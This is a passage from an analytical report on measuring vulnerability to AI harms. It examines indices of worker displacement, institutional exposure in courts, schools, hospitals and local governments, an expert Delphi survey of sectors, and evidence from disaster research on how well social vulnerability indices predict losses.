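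The vulnerable share of workers ranges only from 2.4 to 6.9 per cent across areas, with an average of 3.9 per cent, and nine in ten areas fall between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent. In a town with 100,000 workers, that would be 3,100 to 5,200 people. Sending help to the highest-ranked towns would therefore miss most of the vulnerable workers, who are most numerous in large cities.

The index probably understates the range because it gives each occupation a single national score. A secretary in Laramie gets the same adaptive capacity score as one in Manhattan, even though local job density is one of the four components. The map shows where clerical jobs are, but not where clerks have the least savings or the fewest other employers.

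### What the index leaves out

Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that people in the same occupation can differ greatly. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects, a 30-year-old in San Francisco with varied experience and a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. The index gives them the same score. It also leaves out income, union membership, and the loss of meaning and identity that can follow losing a job. The wealth figures are less reliable for some occupations because the survey is designed to represent the population as a whole, not each occupation.

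A more serious problem is that most of the evidence behind the four components comes from fairly isolated job losses, such as those after a plant closes. If AI affects many related occupations at once, workers' own characteristics may matter less than whether other jobs are available. The transferability formula doesn't account for this. A payroll clerk's skills may closely match an office clerk's, and the formula counts that as a way out even though both occupations are highly exposed. Displaced clerks could also crowd into work with little AI exposure, such as child care, and make people already in those jobs more vulnerable.

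### Does exposure predict who uses AI?

The exposure half of the index is easier to check, because surveys record who uses AI at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. It measured the share of workers in each occupation who used generative AI, and compared that share with three versions of the Eloundou ratings and with measures by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Michael Webb, and Edward Felten and colleagues.

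| Exposure measure | What it captures | Variation in use between occupations explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, 2018 | Tasks suited to machine learning | 0.6 |
| Eloundou, strict | Tasks a language model could speed up alone | 4.5 |
| Webb, 2020 | Overlap between job tasks and AI patents | 22.8 |
| Eloundou, middle | As above, plus half credit for tasks needing extra software | 40.2 |
| Eloundou, broad | As above, but with full credit for those tasks | 49.6 |
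| Felten, 2021 | Abilities a job needs that AI has shown | 52.9 |

Manning and Aguirre used the middle Eloundou version, which predicts AI use fairly well but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Its ratings are for GPT-4, and Bick and colleagues cite work showing that the same method gives notably different scores with newer models. Some of the link between exposure scores and AI use may not be specific to AI. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that its exposure index also predicted the use of other workplace software. Controlling for that software reduced the index's link with AI use by about a third, from 0.226 to 0.149.

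The largest errors are for some of the jobs that most concern Manning and Aguirre. Based on the broad Eloundou version, Bick and colleagues would have expected 61 per cent of medical secretaries to use generative AI, but only 16.8 per cent did. For receptionists, who narrowly miss the low-capacity group, the expected share was 54 per cent and the actual share was 7.6 per cent. Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills, confidential data and compliance rules may limit clerical workers' use of AI.

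These jobs could still be at risk despite low AI use. A clinic could replace its receptionist with an automated telephone system, and the survey would not count this as adoption because the receptionist never used the system. Workers' use of AI is therefore better evidence of whether AI helps with a job than of whether an employer will eliminate it.

*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap between exposure and use with comparative advantage. An employer has to consider both whether AI can do a task and whether it is worth its cost compared with a particular worker. Suppose AI can do what a translator or a filing clerk does in an hour for $25, including the cost of checking the results. Using AI saves money if the translator costs $40 an hour, but not if the clerk costs $20, even if both jobs are equally exposed.

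Lindenlaub and colleagues used a 2024 survey of German employees to estimate workers' productivity relative to their pay, AI's productivity at each task and the cost of using it. Their index accounts for almost 60 per cent of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14 per cent for exposure alone. The comparison somewhat favours their index, because they inferred the costs of using AI from data on who had adopted it. Exposure also predicted AI use much better in the US survey, so the 14 per cent may partly reflect the country or year of the German survey.

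Even so, the two approaches differ substantially for about 30 per cent of workers. A similar discrepancy in the United States could greatly change who counts as vulnerable, because the vulnerable group makes up only 4.2 per cent of the workforce. An improved index could replace exposure with a measure that includes wages and the cost of AI, though it would need frequent updates as AI gets cheaper.

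### Who has lost out so far

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses from AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

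The difference came from employers hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations, not from those workers becoming more likely to leave or lose their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly used it to help with their own work.

It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Employment trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. A Brookings review called claims of harm to particular groups premature. It cited one study in which unemployment rose less in exposed occupations, and another in which job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022,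 before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked, and that controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes it.

If AI is responsible, the people it has hurt most so far are largely not the ones the index identifies. Manning and Aguirre treat a high share of workers over 55 as a source of vulnerability, and their data cover only people who already have jobs. The index therefore leaves out a 23-year-old who can't get hired, however small her savings. This doesn't contradict the index, which estimates who would cope worst after losing a job, not who is most likely to lose one. But a government that used it to decide whom to help would overlook people trying to start their careers. An additional index could cover school leavers and recent graduates, using their savings, debts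 and qualifications.

Earlier technologies may also be a poor guide to which workers AI will hurt. Papanikolaou describes research he took part in, which showed that between 1980 and 2010, technologies that raised demand for a US occupation still tended to lower the earnings of people already in it, particularly older workers and those with high pay for their occupation. New entrants often gained, whereas in the ADP data they have fallen behind.

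To test the adaptive capacity half of the index, researchers would need to follow people after they lose their jobs and check whether those from low-scoring occupations take longer to find work or earn less when they do. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* offers related evidence that training raised the earnings of displaced workers with high AI exposure by about $1,470 a quarter on average, though the gains came mostly from recent years, when employers were short of staff. A worker's ability to recover therefore depends partly on how many employers are hiring, which none of the four components measures. Hiring has slowed across all age groups since 2022.

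## Measuring the vulnerability of institutions and sectors

The benefits office that stopped the two claimants' payments is also vulnerable. It took ten weeks to restore the woman's money. If claimants start writing appeals with chatbots and the number of appeals triples while the office keeps the same four caseworkers, everyone will wait much longer, including people who wrote their appeals without one. An index that scores only people would not capture this risk, because the claimants' own circumstances have not changed.

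### What makes an organisation vulnerable

An organisation depends on an AI system if its work stops or goes wrong when the system does. A hospital that uses software to move urgent scans up the queue becomes more dependent once nobody on the staff is used to sorting them by hand. Dependence can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* surveyed the chief information security officers of all 50 US states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands, and several complained that suppliers switch on AI features in products that agencies already use. A list of the AI systems an agency has bought will therefore understate its dependence.

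Even an organisation that has never bought an AI system is exposed to outsiders' use of AI. A criminal can use it to write convincing emails to a school's payroll office, and a litigant can use it to produce a long complaint in an evening.

The harm depends partly on how well the organisation can check what it receives. Courts still check legal citations largely by hand, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). Suppose a court receives 40 filings a week with 12 citations each, and a clerk needs five minutes per citation. Checking them all takes 40 hours, or one clerk's working week. If filings rise by half to 60 a week, with 20 citations each, checking takes 100 hours, two and a half times as long.

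A fallback matters when a system fails altogether. The Washington Examiner's *Districts brace for growing costs as cyber criminals target schools* describes how hackers hit one rural US school district during midterm exams. The district cancelled classes, and parents had to find childcare. Cafeteria staff scrambled to help pupils who relied on school meals, and final-year students could not get transcripts for their college applications. Printed meal lists and an offline copy of the transcripts would have prevented some of this at little cost.

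Recovery takes money and staff. A large hospital group can hire outside specialists the same day, while a small town may have one IT employee, who also manages the phone system.

Attacks and submissions count as exposure, and dependence is partly exposure and partly sensitivity. The ability to check, a fallback and the means to recover count as adaptive capacity.

### Indicators for four kinds of institution

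The table suggests one or two indicators of each property for a court, a school district, a hospital and a local government.

| | Court | School district | Hospital | Local government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI | Share of orders or translations drafted with AI | Number of administrative and teaching systems with AI features switched on | Share of scans or alerts that software sorts before a clinician sees them | Share of benefit and permit decisions based on software |
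| Attacks and submissions | Filings from people without lawyers, per clerk | Fraudulent emails reaching staff, per 100 accounts | Attempted intrusions; suppliers with access to the network | Appeals, complaints and records requests per caseworker |
| Ability to check | Clerk hours per filing; access to a legal database | A second person confirms changes to bank details | Clinician time set aside to review software's output | Staff able to spot duplicate or false submissions |
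| Fallback | Paper filing, tested in the past year | Offline copies of transcripts and meal lists | Hours of safe operation on paper; distance to the next hospital | Ability to pay benefits and answer emergency calls by hand |
| Means to recover | Backlog; unfilled posts | Security budget and IT staff per 1,000 pupils | Days of operating costs held in cash | Reserves; access to a state response team |

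Some of the data exist. Courts record whether litigants have lawyers, and many hospitals publish accounts. The Center for Internet Security's *K-12 Orgs Concerned about Security Budget, Threats* describes the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, which gives a broad picture of how mature security is across US state and local bodies. Fallbacks are the hardest to measure through desk research, and the best evidence would come from switching a system off for a morning and seeing what work stops.

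The attack indicators can mislead, because a district has to detect an intrusion before it can report one. A district with no monitoring will look safer than a neighbour that watches its network closely. An index should therefore never treat a low number of reported attacks as a sign of safety without checking how well the district monitors its network. Criminals could also use the scores to pick targets, as they could with data on likely scam victims, so a state agency would have to keep at least the individual districts' scores private.

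### What 272 experts thought

Nobody has collected such indicators for a large set of institutions. The broadest evidence available is expert opinion about whole sectors. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers a survey several times and sees the group's anonymous answers between rounds so that members can reconsider. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

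The experts rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 sectors were to each of 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI-assisted weapons. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

The study counts exposure as part of vulnerability and defines it as how far an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". Sensitivity has its usual meaning but includes indirect harm. The study has no separate question about the ability to cope or recover.

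For almost every risk, the median vulnerability rating was 4 or 5 for AI users and for "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions. Companies that develop AI mostly got 3 or 4. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, were rated the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks, though exceptions included environmental harm and cyberattacks.

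Information, finance and national security ranked as the most vulnerable sectors. The information sector covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Health care had a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Sectors that use less AI, such as hotels and restaurants, farming, and manufacturing, mostly scored 2 or 3.

### What the ratings can show

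The ratings are most useful for deciding which risks to look into. The project's results page, MIT's *Delphi findings*, gives the example of someone in health care who wants to know which AI risks to focus on. A hospital manager could reasonably start with privacy and overreliance. A health ministry can't use the ratings to identify which hospitals need help.

One reason is that the categories are broad. "Public administration" includes courts, police departments, prisons, city councils, state legislatures and governors' offices, so a state supreme court and a village council with two employees share a rating. "Finance and insurance" includes both global banks and small credit unions. If the large institutions in a sector are well protected and the small ones are not, the sector's median doesn't accurately describe either group.

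The definition also raises the ratings of some sectors. Banks score highly on exposure and sensitivity because they use a lot of AI and would lose a lot if it failed, but they also have security teams and capital to help them recover. A rural clinic may use little AI and have no means of recovering from an attack, but only its low use of AI clearly affects its rating. One expert singled out sectors that rely heavily on AI for important decisions and would suffer severe, immediate damage if it failed. That is a sensible answer to the study's question, but it leaves out the ability to recover.

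The results also depend on who answered. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a role such as AI research or AI policy, or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. A school district's head of IT or a court clerk would not normally have qualified. Of the 227 experts who gave a type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations and only 12 in government. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79 per cent were in Europe or North America, two were in Africa and three in Latin America or the Caribbean. About one in five of those the team invited directly or through colleagues took part, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts.

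The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the co-authors work there. According to the paper, the bank had no influence on the results. Nothing suggests otherwise, but the bank's involvement is one more reason to confirm finance's high rating with data.

### Agreement and accuracy

The experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the actor ratings with a median of 5 (extreme vulnerability), but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3 (moderate vulnerability).

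Some of this gap may result from how consensus was defined. According to the paper's methods section, consensus required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, which is already close to the 60 per cent threshold. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half chose 3. For example, if 30 per cent of experts choose 2, 40 per cent choose 3 and 30 per cent choose 4, all of them are within one point of the median, but there is no consensus because only 40 per cent are exactly on it.

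It is unclear how much this matters, because the paper describes the rule in three ways. The supplement puts the second condition at 50 per cent instead of 60, and the chart notes mention only the first condition. If the percentages were based on the first condition alone, moderate ratings could meet it more easily, since three of the five possible answers are within a point of 3 and only two are within a point of 5. That would make the experts' disagreement about moderate ratings even more striking.

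Experts disagree about the middle of the scale, which is also where an index is most useful. Few people need an index to know that the armed forces are vulnerable to cyberattacks, but a government with money to help only some public services has to separate the moderately vulnerable from the fairly vulnerable.

Agreement among the experts doesn't make a rating correct either. Between rounds, they saw charts of each other's answers, and the survey form came pre-filled with their own earlier ones. This can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also pull people towards the majority. The experts may also share sources and blind spots. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, meaning that better evidence could in principle settle it. Better evidence could also overturn ratings on which the experts agree.

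### Fabricated citations and the size of the law firm

Courts provide some of the best records of AI causing trouble for institutions. Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, which lawyers and litigants then cite. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) had cited a tracker, apparently the same one, with 2,203. Someone has to check the citations in each such filing, and the court may then have to hold a hearing and decide on a penalty.

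Judges have also been involved in incidents of fabricated citations. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) lists 16 such judges in figures updated to April 2026.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which lawyers were responsible. Her sample of 114 US cases up to October 2025 involved 129 law firms and government offices. Of these, 50.4 per cent were solo practices and 39.5 per cent were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only 11 were firms with more than 25 lawyers.

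Most American law firms are small, as Pfefferkorn points out, so small firms would dominate the list even if size had no effect on vulnerability to AI's mistakes. Size could plausibly matter, because a lawyer who works alone has no junior colleague to check citations and often too little time to do it. But an American Bar Foundation count for 2005 found that 49 per cent of US lawyers in private practice worked alone, which is almost the same as solo practices' share of the sample. Firms with more than 100 lawyers do look under-represented, since they employed about 16 per cent of private practitioners in 2005 but account for only seven of the 129 entries. The comparison is rough because the count is old and lawyers at large firms probably spend less of their time on court filings.

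The data lack a denominator. Calculating a rate would require the number of AI-assisted filings by firms of each size, including those whose errors nobody noticed. Large firms may catch more errors before filing, or they may be better at keeping them out of a judge's written decision. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, notes that the database as a whole also lacks a denominator. It counted the US entries in October 2026 and found that 885 of 1,492 involved people representing themselves, compared with 587 involving lawyers.

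For a court, the volume and type of filings are more useful measures. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million US federal civil cases from the 2008 to 2025 fiscal years, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9 per cent after it. The average number of cases these plaintiffs filed each quarter rose by 55 per cent, from 4,152 to 6,423.

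Total filings rose by only 2.9 per cent, because cases with lawyers became slightly less common. An index that measured the burden on courts by their total caseload would therefore have shown almost none of the change. Filings per clerk from people without lawyers, the indicator in the table above, would have shown it. The increase also varied by type of case. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by 8.3 percentage points in the "other statutory" category and 7.4 in civil rights, but fell in immigration and social security.

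The study does not show that AI caused the rise, but the timing fits, since the share had been nearly flat for years and then climbed steadily. Cohen-Sasson also checked the wording of complaints in those two categories for signs of AI. Among newer complaints that were not on standard court forms, 13.9 per cent appeared to be AI-written, after the rate of false alarms in older complaints was subtracted. The complaints that appeared to be AI-written contained more citations than the others, and courts dismissed them more often (61.1 per cent compared with 53.6 per cent). They were also concentrated in certain federal circuits.

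Some people who file without lawyers have good claims that they could never have put into writing before, so an increase in these filings is not simply a hazard. The indicator should be reported with clerk hours per filing, because the court is vulnerable if it can't tell those claims from the rest in a reasonable time.

### Attacks on hospitals, schools and local governments

Cyberattack figures provide a rough check on the experts' ranking of sectors, although they do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. According to the news site CyberScoop, the sectors that reported the most ransomware to the FBI in 2025 were health care, manufacturing, financial services, government and information technology. Finance and information are high on both lists, but the Delphi panel put manufacturing in one of the least vulnerable groups, together with farming, mining and construction.

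The experts may still be right, because they gave manufacturing a low rating across all 24 risks, most of which have nothing to do with ransomware. The FBI's figures also count complaints, so a sector with more companies will tend to have more of them. But a factory can be a good target for AI-assisted extortion even if it uses no AI, because each day of stopped production costs money. A definition of exposure based on contact with AI systems is likely to miss this risk.

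Health care's lead over financial services in reported cyber incidents may be smaller than it appears. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) reported 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in health care, a total of 642, against 447 incidents in financial services. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* gives the same number of breaches but only 278 ransomware attacks. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, the AHA seems to have mistaken the total for the number of ransomware attacks and counted the breaches twice. If so, and if the figure for financial services is correct, health care led by 13 incidents, not 195. Hospitals may still be more vulnerable because an attack can delay treatment, but a count of attacks doesn't measure that sensitivity.

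The most widely quoted figure for schools is that 82 per cent of reporting organisations felt the effects of a cyber threat between July 2023 and December 2024. It comes from the *2025 CIS MS-ISAC K-12 Cybersecurity Report*, for which the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit that monitors threats for state and local bodies, analysed more than 5,000 school organisations. The report's announcement gives 9,300 confirmed incidents, but its download page, headed *2025 CIS MS-ISAC K-12 State of Cybersecurity Report*, gives 8,100 for the same period.

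Whichever number is right, having been attacked is a poor indicator of vulnerability, because it is true of four in five schools. The effects of an attack, such as how many days of teaching a district lost, would distinguish schools better. Capacity may also vary more than exposure. *Cybersecurity Governance in California K-12 School Districts* (Lee, 2026) describes districts with understaffed IT teams and no dedicated security budget, both of which an agency could record fairly easily. *K–12 Schools are Shifting To a Longer-Term Cyber Resilience Strategy* (EdTech Magazine, 2026) reports that confirmed ransomware attacks on US educational institutions fell by 9 per cent from 2024 to 2025, so attacks are not rising everywhere.

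Evidence on local governments is mostly opinion. In the NASCIO and Deloitte survey, 63 per cent of state security chiefs were "not very confident" that local governments and public universities could protect public data, up from 35 per cent in 2022. The Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure* (2025) reports that 68 per cent of state, local, tribal and territorial organisations lack the budget for major security priorities, and that small and rural communities are disproportionately vulnerable. Both sources have an interest in the answer, because Deloitte sells security services and the center published its figures while asking Congress to keep funding its work.

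The decline in confidence may be due more to tight budgets and old equipment than to AI. The security chiefs named outdated systems, insufficient funding and more sophisticated threats as their three main obstacles, and 16 per cent had budget cuts, compared with none in 2024. They were also somewhat less worried about future AI-enabled attacks than in the previous survey. An index for local governments could therefore start with budgets, staff and the age of systems, which affect how well they can defend against any attack.

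### Countries that are ready for AI

Existing country-level indices mostly measure readiness to adopt AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, released in 2024, covers 174 economies. It averages four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, Singapore (0.80), Denmark (0.78) and the United States (0.77) scored highest.

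A country that is ready for AI will use more of it, and its people will be more exposed to its failures. Subtracting these scores from 1, which would give Denmark 0.22, therefore does not measure vulnerability. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that Denmark's benefits agency was using up to 60 algorithms to flag possible fraud. A Danish claimant can therefore face a hazard that does not exist in a country where officials keep benefit records on paper. The IMF's own estimates also put exposure to AI higher in richer countries, at about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries.

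Unprepared countries are also exposed to harm from AI. People in a country with slow internet and no AI industry can still receive calls from a cloned voice, or get bad medical advice from a foreign chatbot that handles their language poorly. They may also have no regulator to complain to. A vulnerability index could include the parts of the IMF index that resemble adaptive capacity, particularly regulation and labour market policies, but it would have to count digital infrastructure partly as exposure.

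In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) outline a composite measure of how much power different groups, such as technology companies and governments, have to shape AI and its use. It would combine an actor's resources, the means by which it uses them, the scope of what it can influence, and the degree of that influence. They have not calculated the index, and they recommend settling its final form through a process modelled on the Delphi method.

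Power is related to vulnerability but, like readiness, is not its reverse, since a powerful company can still be a target for attack. When a supplier switches on an AI feature in software that a school district can't afford to replace, the district becomes more dependent on AI even if it doesn't want to. None of the indicators proposed above for school districts records whether the district could have refused, so the cost of changing suppliers would be a reasonable addition.

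## How well vulnerability indices predict disaster losses

A vulnerability index implies that people or places with high scores will suffer more than others facing the same hazard. Researchers could have checked this against many floods and hurricanes, but few have. *A systematic scoping review of the Social Vulnerability Index* covers 246 articles from 2003 to 2021 that applied such indices in 91 countries. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, searched for studies from 2008 to 2017 that compared an index with the outcome of a natural disaster, and found 11. Only about half of these accounted for the hazard's severity in each place.

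### Agreement, stability and observed harm

Researchers can check whether an index agrees with other indices (convergent validation), whether its scores stay stable when the data or method changes (robustness validation), and whether high scores correlate with observed harm (construct validation). Only construct validation can show that an index is accurate, because the other two don't compare its scores with harm.

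Agreement proves little, because indices tend to share variables and therefore mistakes. Two indices can even agree closely with each other and give opposite answers about harm. Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues (2016), in *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters*, compared five US indices. Two of them, BRIC and CDRI, measure resilience and correlate at 0.805 in the counties that both cover. Yet counties that BRIC rated as more resilient had larger property losses, while counties that CDRI rated as more resilient had smaller ones. (CDRI covers far fewer counties, which may explain part of the contradiction.)

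Some checks are even easier to pass. In an assessment of their own index, CDC/ATSDR (2024) report that its scores have almost no correlation with the land area of census tracts. This is the desired result, but random numbers would also produce it.

Failing a stability test counts against an index, because contradictory rankings can't all be right. *Where scale matters for social vulnerability indices* compared 32 versions of an index for the United States and found that changing the map's resolution or extent switched a place's vulnerability label in nearly 22 per cent of comparisons. In *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index*, Saba and Ash (2026) simulated the sampling error in the CDC SVI's survey data 10,000 times for eight southeastern states. The simulated index matched the published one for 68 per cent of tracts in the most and least vulnerable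 categories.

An index can be stable and still fail to predict losses, as an alphabetical ranking of counties would. In Saba and Ash's simulations, the most stable part of the CDC SVI was minority status, which consists of one variable that surveys measure fairly well. Being stable and well measured doesn't make minority status a good predictor of who will lose their home.

Researchers have begun to use these methods for digital harms. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (2026) evaluates an index of vulnerability to online scams by changing its weights, running 10,000 simulations with random weights, and comparing it with established indices. These checks can't show whether people with high scores lose more to scams.

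### Four models and one hurricane

Hurricane Sandy flooded the coasts of New York and New Jersey in October 2012. Rufat and colleagues used it to test four models, all built from census survey data for 2008 to 2012:

- SoVI, with 27 variables reduced to eight components.
- The CDC SVI, with 15 variables.
- An index of 26 variables with weights from an expert panel, ranging from 15.9 per cent for income per head to 0.5 per cent for mobile homes.
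- Vulnerability profiles, which sort tracts into five types instead of scoring them. One type, for example, has many older people, nursing-home residents, vacant homes and mobile homes.

The four outcomes, all from FEMA's records of aid to individuals, were the share of residents who applied for aid, the share of renting households with damaged belongings, the share of homes with flood damage, and the verified damage to buildings divided by the tract's median house value. Rufat and colleagues used relative measures because homes in poor areas are worth less, so dollar losses would understate the damage there.

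They controlled for the maximum flood depth in each tract to avoid mistaking the effects of deep water for those of social vulnerability. Neighbouring tracts also resemble each other, but an ordinary regression would treat ten adjacent tracts on one flooded peninsula as ten independent pieces of evidence. They therefore used spatial regression, which includes either the neighbours' outcomes or the neighbours' unexplained errors in the equation. With this correction, SoVI's coefficient for aid applications fell from 0.26 to 0.14.

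The table gives the direction of each relationship that was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The comparison group for both profiles is tracts of medium vulnerability.

| Model | Aid applicants | Affected renters | Damaged homes | Property loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoVI | Positive | None | Positive | None |
| CDC SVI | None | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Expert-weighted index | Positive | Positive | Positive | None |
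| Profile: older people and special needs | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Profile: high vulnerability | None | None | None | Positive |

At a given flood depth, tracts with higher CDC SVI vulnerability scores had less damage on three of the four measures. Yet the three indices correlated with one another at between 0.35 and 0.75, so all of them would have appeared valid in a study that checked only whether they agreed with one another.

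SoVI's positive results are also weak. In the ordinary regressions, SoVI and flood depth together explained no more than 3 per cent of the variation in any outcome. The spatial regressions explained up to 69 per cent, but mostly because outcomes in neighbouring tracts are good predictors of a tract's own outcomes.

The profiles did best, though most of their success comes from the one for older people and special needs. The "high vulnerability" profile, which covers much of the Bronx, Brooklyn and Newark, predicted only property loss. Maximum depth is an imperfect control because it doesn't show how many homes flooded. If tracts with many retirees and vacant homes tend to be in low-lying seaside towns where water reached every street, the older people and special needs profile may have picked up exposure as well as vulnerability. Rufat had developed the profile method and Emrich, a co-author,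 had developed the expert weights, so it would be good for other researchers to test both on another storm.

### Renters in Manhattan

One of SoVI's eight components combines renting with having no car. Higher scores on this component were associated with more aid applications, as expected, but also with fewer affected renters and fewer damaged homes. Rufat and colleagues mapped the component and found high scores in Manhattan, where many well-off people rent and take the subway. In a suburb without buses, by contrast, people without a car may well be unable to afford one.

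Tall buildings probably contributed too. A 14-foot storm surge can ruin the belongings of tenants on the lowest floors but doesn't reach those higher up, so a block of flats will have a low share of affected renters even if the water outside is deep.

The total score hides such problems. SoVI's components had seven significant positive relationships with the outcomes and four negative ones. The three components that account for the least variance had no significant relationships with the outcomes, yet they carry three-eighths of the score's weight because SoVI weights its eight components equally.

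### The CDC team's reply

Flanagan and colleagues, who work on the CDC SVI, objected first to the aid data. They argued that the people least able to deal with FEMA's bureaucracy may be the most vulnerable, and suggested using aerial or satellite images to find damage in flooded areas where nobody had applied for aid.

This is their best objection, and it applies to all four outcomes because FEMA inspects a home only after someone applies. The study also left out tracts with no recorded outcome, so it would have missed a flooded neighbourhood where nobody managed to apply. However, some of the bias could be in the opposite direction, since the aid is for losses that insurance doesn't cover and for people who can't afford disaster loans. The objection also doesn't explain why the CDC SVI did worse than SoVI on the same records.

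They also found inconsistencies in the data. The paper refers to 3,947 tracts, but the file they received from Rufat had 1,205, because Rufat and colleagues built the models for every tract in the affected counties and then tested only those in the flood zone. A more worrying problem is that 203 tracts in the file had a flood depth of zero although FEMA's maps showed water there. If the regressions used this file, the one for aid applications had a false zero for flood depth, its main control, in at least 82 of its 1,084 tracts. The paper's own summary of the depths contains no zeros, so the published results may come from a different version of the data.

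Flanagan and colleagues replied that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown how vulnerable Manhattan can be, as a dense high-rise district with few cars and few ways out. Both sides could be right, because lacking a car matters to someone who has to leave Manhattan in a hurry but has little bearing on whether a flood will damage their flat. Flanagan and colleagues also thought it unsurprising that the CDC SVI was negatively related to housing damage, since expensive homes line the shore and poorer people live further inland. But the control for flood depth should have accounted for this difference in exposure, though it may have done so badly.

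Flanagan and colleagues' broadest objection was that "no single, tangible outcome representing social vulnerability exists". They accepted that the index had failed to identify the most vulnerable people in this study, but warned against judging it poor in all contexts on the basis of one storm. In *Answer to the CDC*, Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2020) presented this as agreement with their findings and conclusions, although the concession was narrower than that.

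Social vulnerability has no single outcome, but an index should still be tested. Before testing it, its makers can say which outcomes it should predict for each use, such as how many people will need transport in an evacuation or how long a neighbourhood will take to recover. If they choose the outcomes only after seeing the results, they can explain away any failure by saying the index was tested against the wrong outcome.

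The 2024 assessment by CDC/ATSDR makes the CDC SVI easier to test by specifying when to use it. It recommends the index for long or widespread emergencies, such as extreme heat, and for tracking recovery, but not for predicting deaths in sudden disasters. In Georgia, each 10 per cent rise in a county's ranking was associated with 31 per cent more heat deaths. The index had no significant association with deaths from Hurricane Sandy or the tornadoes of April 2011. CDC/ATSDR made this distinction after seeing the results, but it can be tested in future disasters.

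The assessment is still more favorable to the index than the evidence warrants. Its table of tests omits the study of Hurricane Sandy by Rufat and colleagues. The evidence on recovery comes from the return of mail delivery after Hurricane Katrina and from HIV testing rates after Sandy. Physical damage seemed to matter more than social vulnerability for the testing rates.

### Storms in the Southeast and floods in Italy

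Bakkensen and colleagues tested their five indices on ten southeastern states from 2000 to 2012. Their data cover more than 67,000 cases of a disaster hitting a county, with over $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths. For losses they estimated this equation:

ln(L) = β₀ + β₁I + β₂ln(C) + β₃ln(M) + β₄ln(R) + error

L is the county's loss from one event, and I is its index score. C is the value of its buildings and other capital, M is the strength of the event, and R is the number of disasters the county had over the period. A vulnerability index passes the test if β₁ is positive and statistically significant.

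SoVI and the CDC SVI both passed. Their coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in a county's vulnerability score corresponds to losses about 17 per cent higher for SoVI and about 10 per cent higher for the CDC SVI. These differences are small, but with 41,916 cases in each regression, even small differences are statistically significant. All the variables together explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in losses.

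Results for the other outcomes were less consistent. SoVI was positively related to disaster declarations but not significantly related to deaths. The CDC SVI was positively related to deaths, but the relationship was significant only at the 10 per cent level and its sign reversed in some versions of the analysis. The CDC SVI was negatively related to declarations, which depend partly on politics.

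The CDC SVI predicted property losses better in Bakkensen and colleagues' data than it did in Sandy, perhaps because the kinds of disaster differed. Their data include hail, thunderstorms and tornadoes, which hit rich and poor areas inland, whereas Sandy's surge hit a coast where homes are expensive.

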